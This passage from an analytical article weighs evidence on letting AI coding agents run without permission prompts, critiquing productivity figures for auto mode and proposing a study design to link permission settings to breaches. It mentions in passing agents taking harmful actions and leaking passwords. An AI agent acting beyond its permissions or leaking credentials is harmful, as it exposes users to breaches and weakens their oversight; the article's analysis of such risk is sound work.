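People also turn off prompts because they expect to get more done. Business customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If auto mode caused that difference, it is a large benefit to weigh against the risk, but Anthropic doesn't describe adjusting for differences between adopters and other customers.

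The whole 25% could arise because developers who already submit more pull requests are more likely to adopt auto mode. Suppose half of developers submit 12 pull requests a month and the other half submit 8, and auto mode has no effect on either. If the busier half makes up three quarters of adopters but only a fifth of non-adopters, adopters average 11 pull requests and non-adopters 8.8, a difference of 25%. Auto mode probably does save some time, since the agent no longer waits for answers, but we can't tell how much from the 25% figure.

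Jellyfish Research's data have a similar problem. The longest agent turns produced about 20 times as many code submissions as ordinary ones, but judging by the durations it reports, they also lasted more than 20 times as long. Long turns with little supervision added about 11 times as many lines of code as those with much supervision, but people may supervise more closely when the task is difficult or the agent is going wrong.

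Users' own impressions are not a reliable alternative. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites a study in which AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down even though they believed they were working faster. Current agents are far better, but a user can still misjudge the time saved.

Whether the risk is worth taking can depend on how much working without prompts actually increases output. At 50 cents a minute, a developer's year of 2,000 hours costs $60,000. A 25% gain in pull requests is worth $15,000 and a 5% gain is worth $3,000, if the extra pull requests are as valuable as the others. If working without prompts adds a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million leak, the expected loss is $10,000, so only the larger gain would justify the risk.

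### The missing link between settings and breaches

No public dataset links users' permission settings to how often they suffer breaches. Product data record settings but not confirmed losses, and breach notices don't record what the victims' agents were allowed to do.

The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions under manual approval and in auto mode. It lacks the totals discussed earlier, and its data came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use it. The comparison also counts harmful actions by the agent whether or not an attacker was involved, so it can't show how many breaches either setting allowed.

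Anthropic could produce better evidence from its own rollout. Auto mode became the default for Pro, Max and Team plans in August and for Enterprise customers later. The company could compare how the rate of confirmed harm changed in each group between those dates. Comparing changes would control for lasting differences between the groups, such as Enterprise customers doing riskier work.

Detecting a change in the breach rate would take a lot of data, because breaches are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1 breach in 10,000 sessions to 1 in 20,000, Anthropic would need about 1.1 million sessions from each group both before and after the change. It used 500,000 sessions for a single chart in its study of autonomy, so the number of sessions is probably not the main obstacle. Confirming the breaches would be harder, because a stolen password may cause no visible damage until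 weeks after the agent leaked it.
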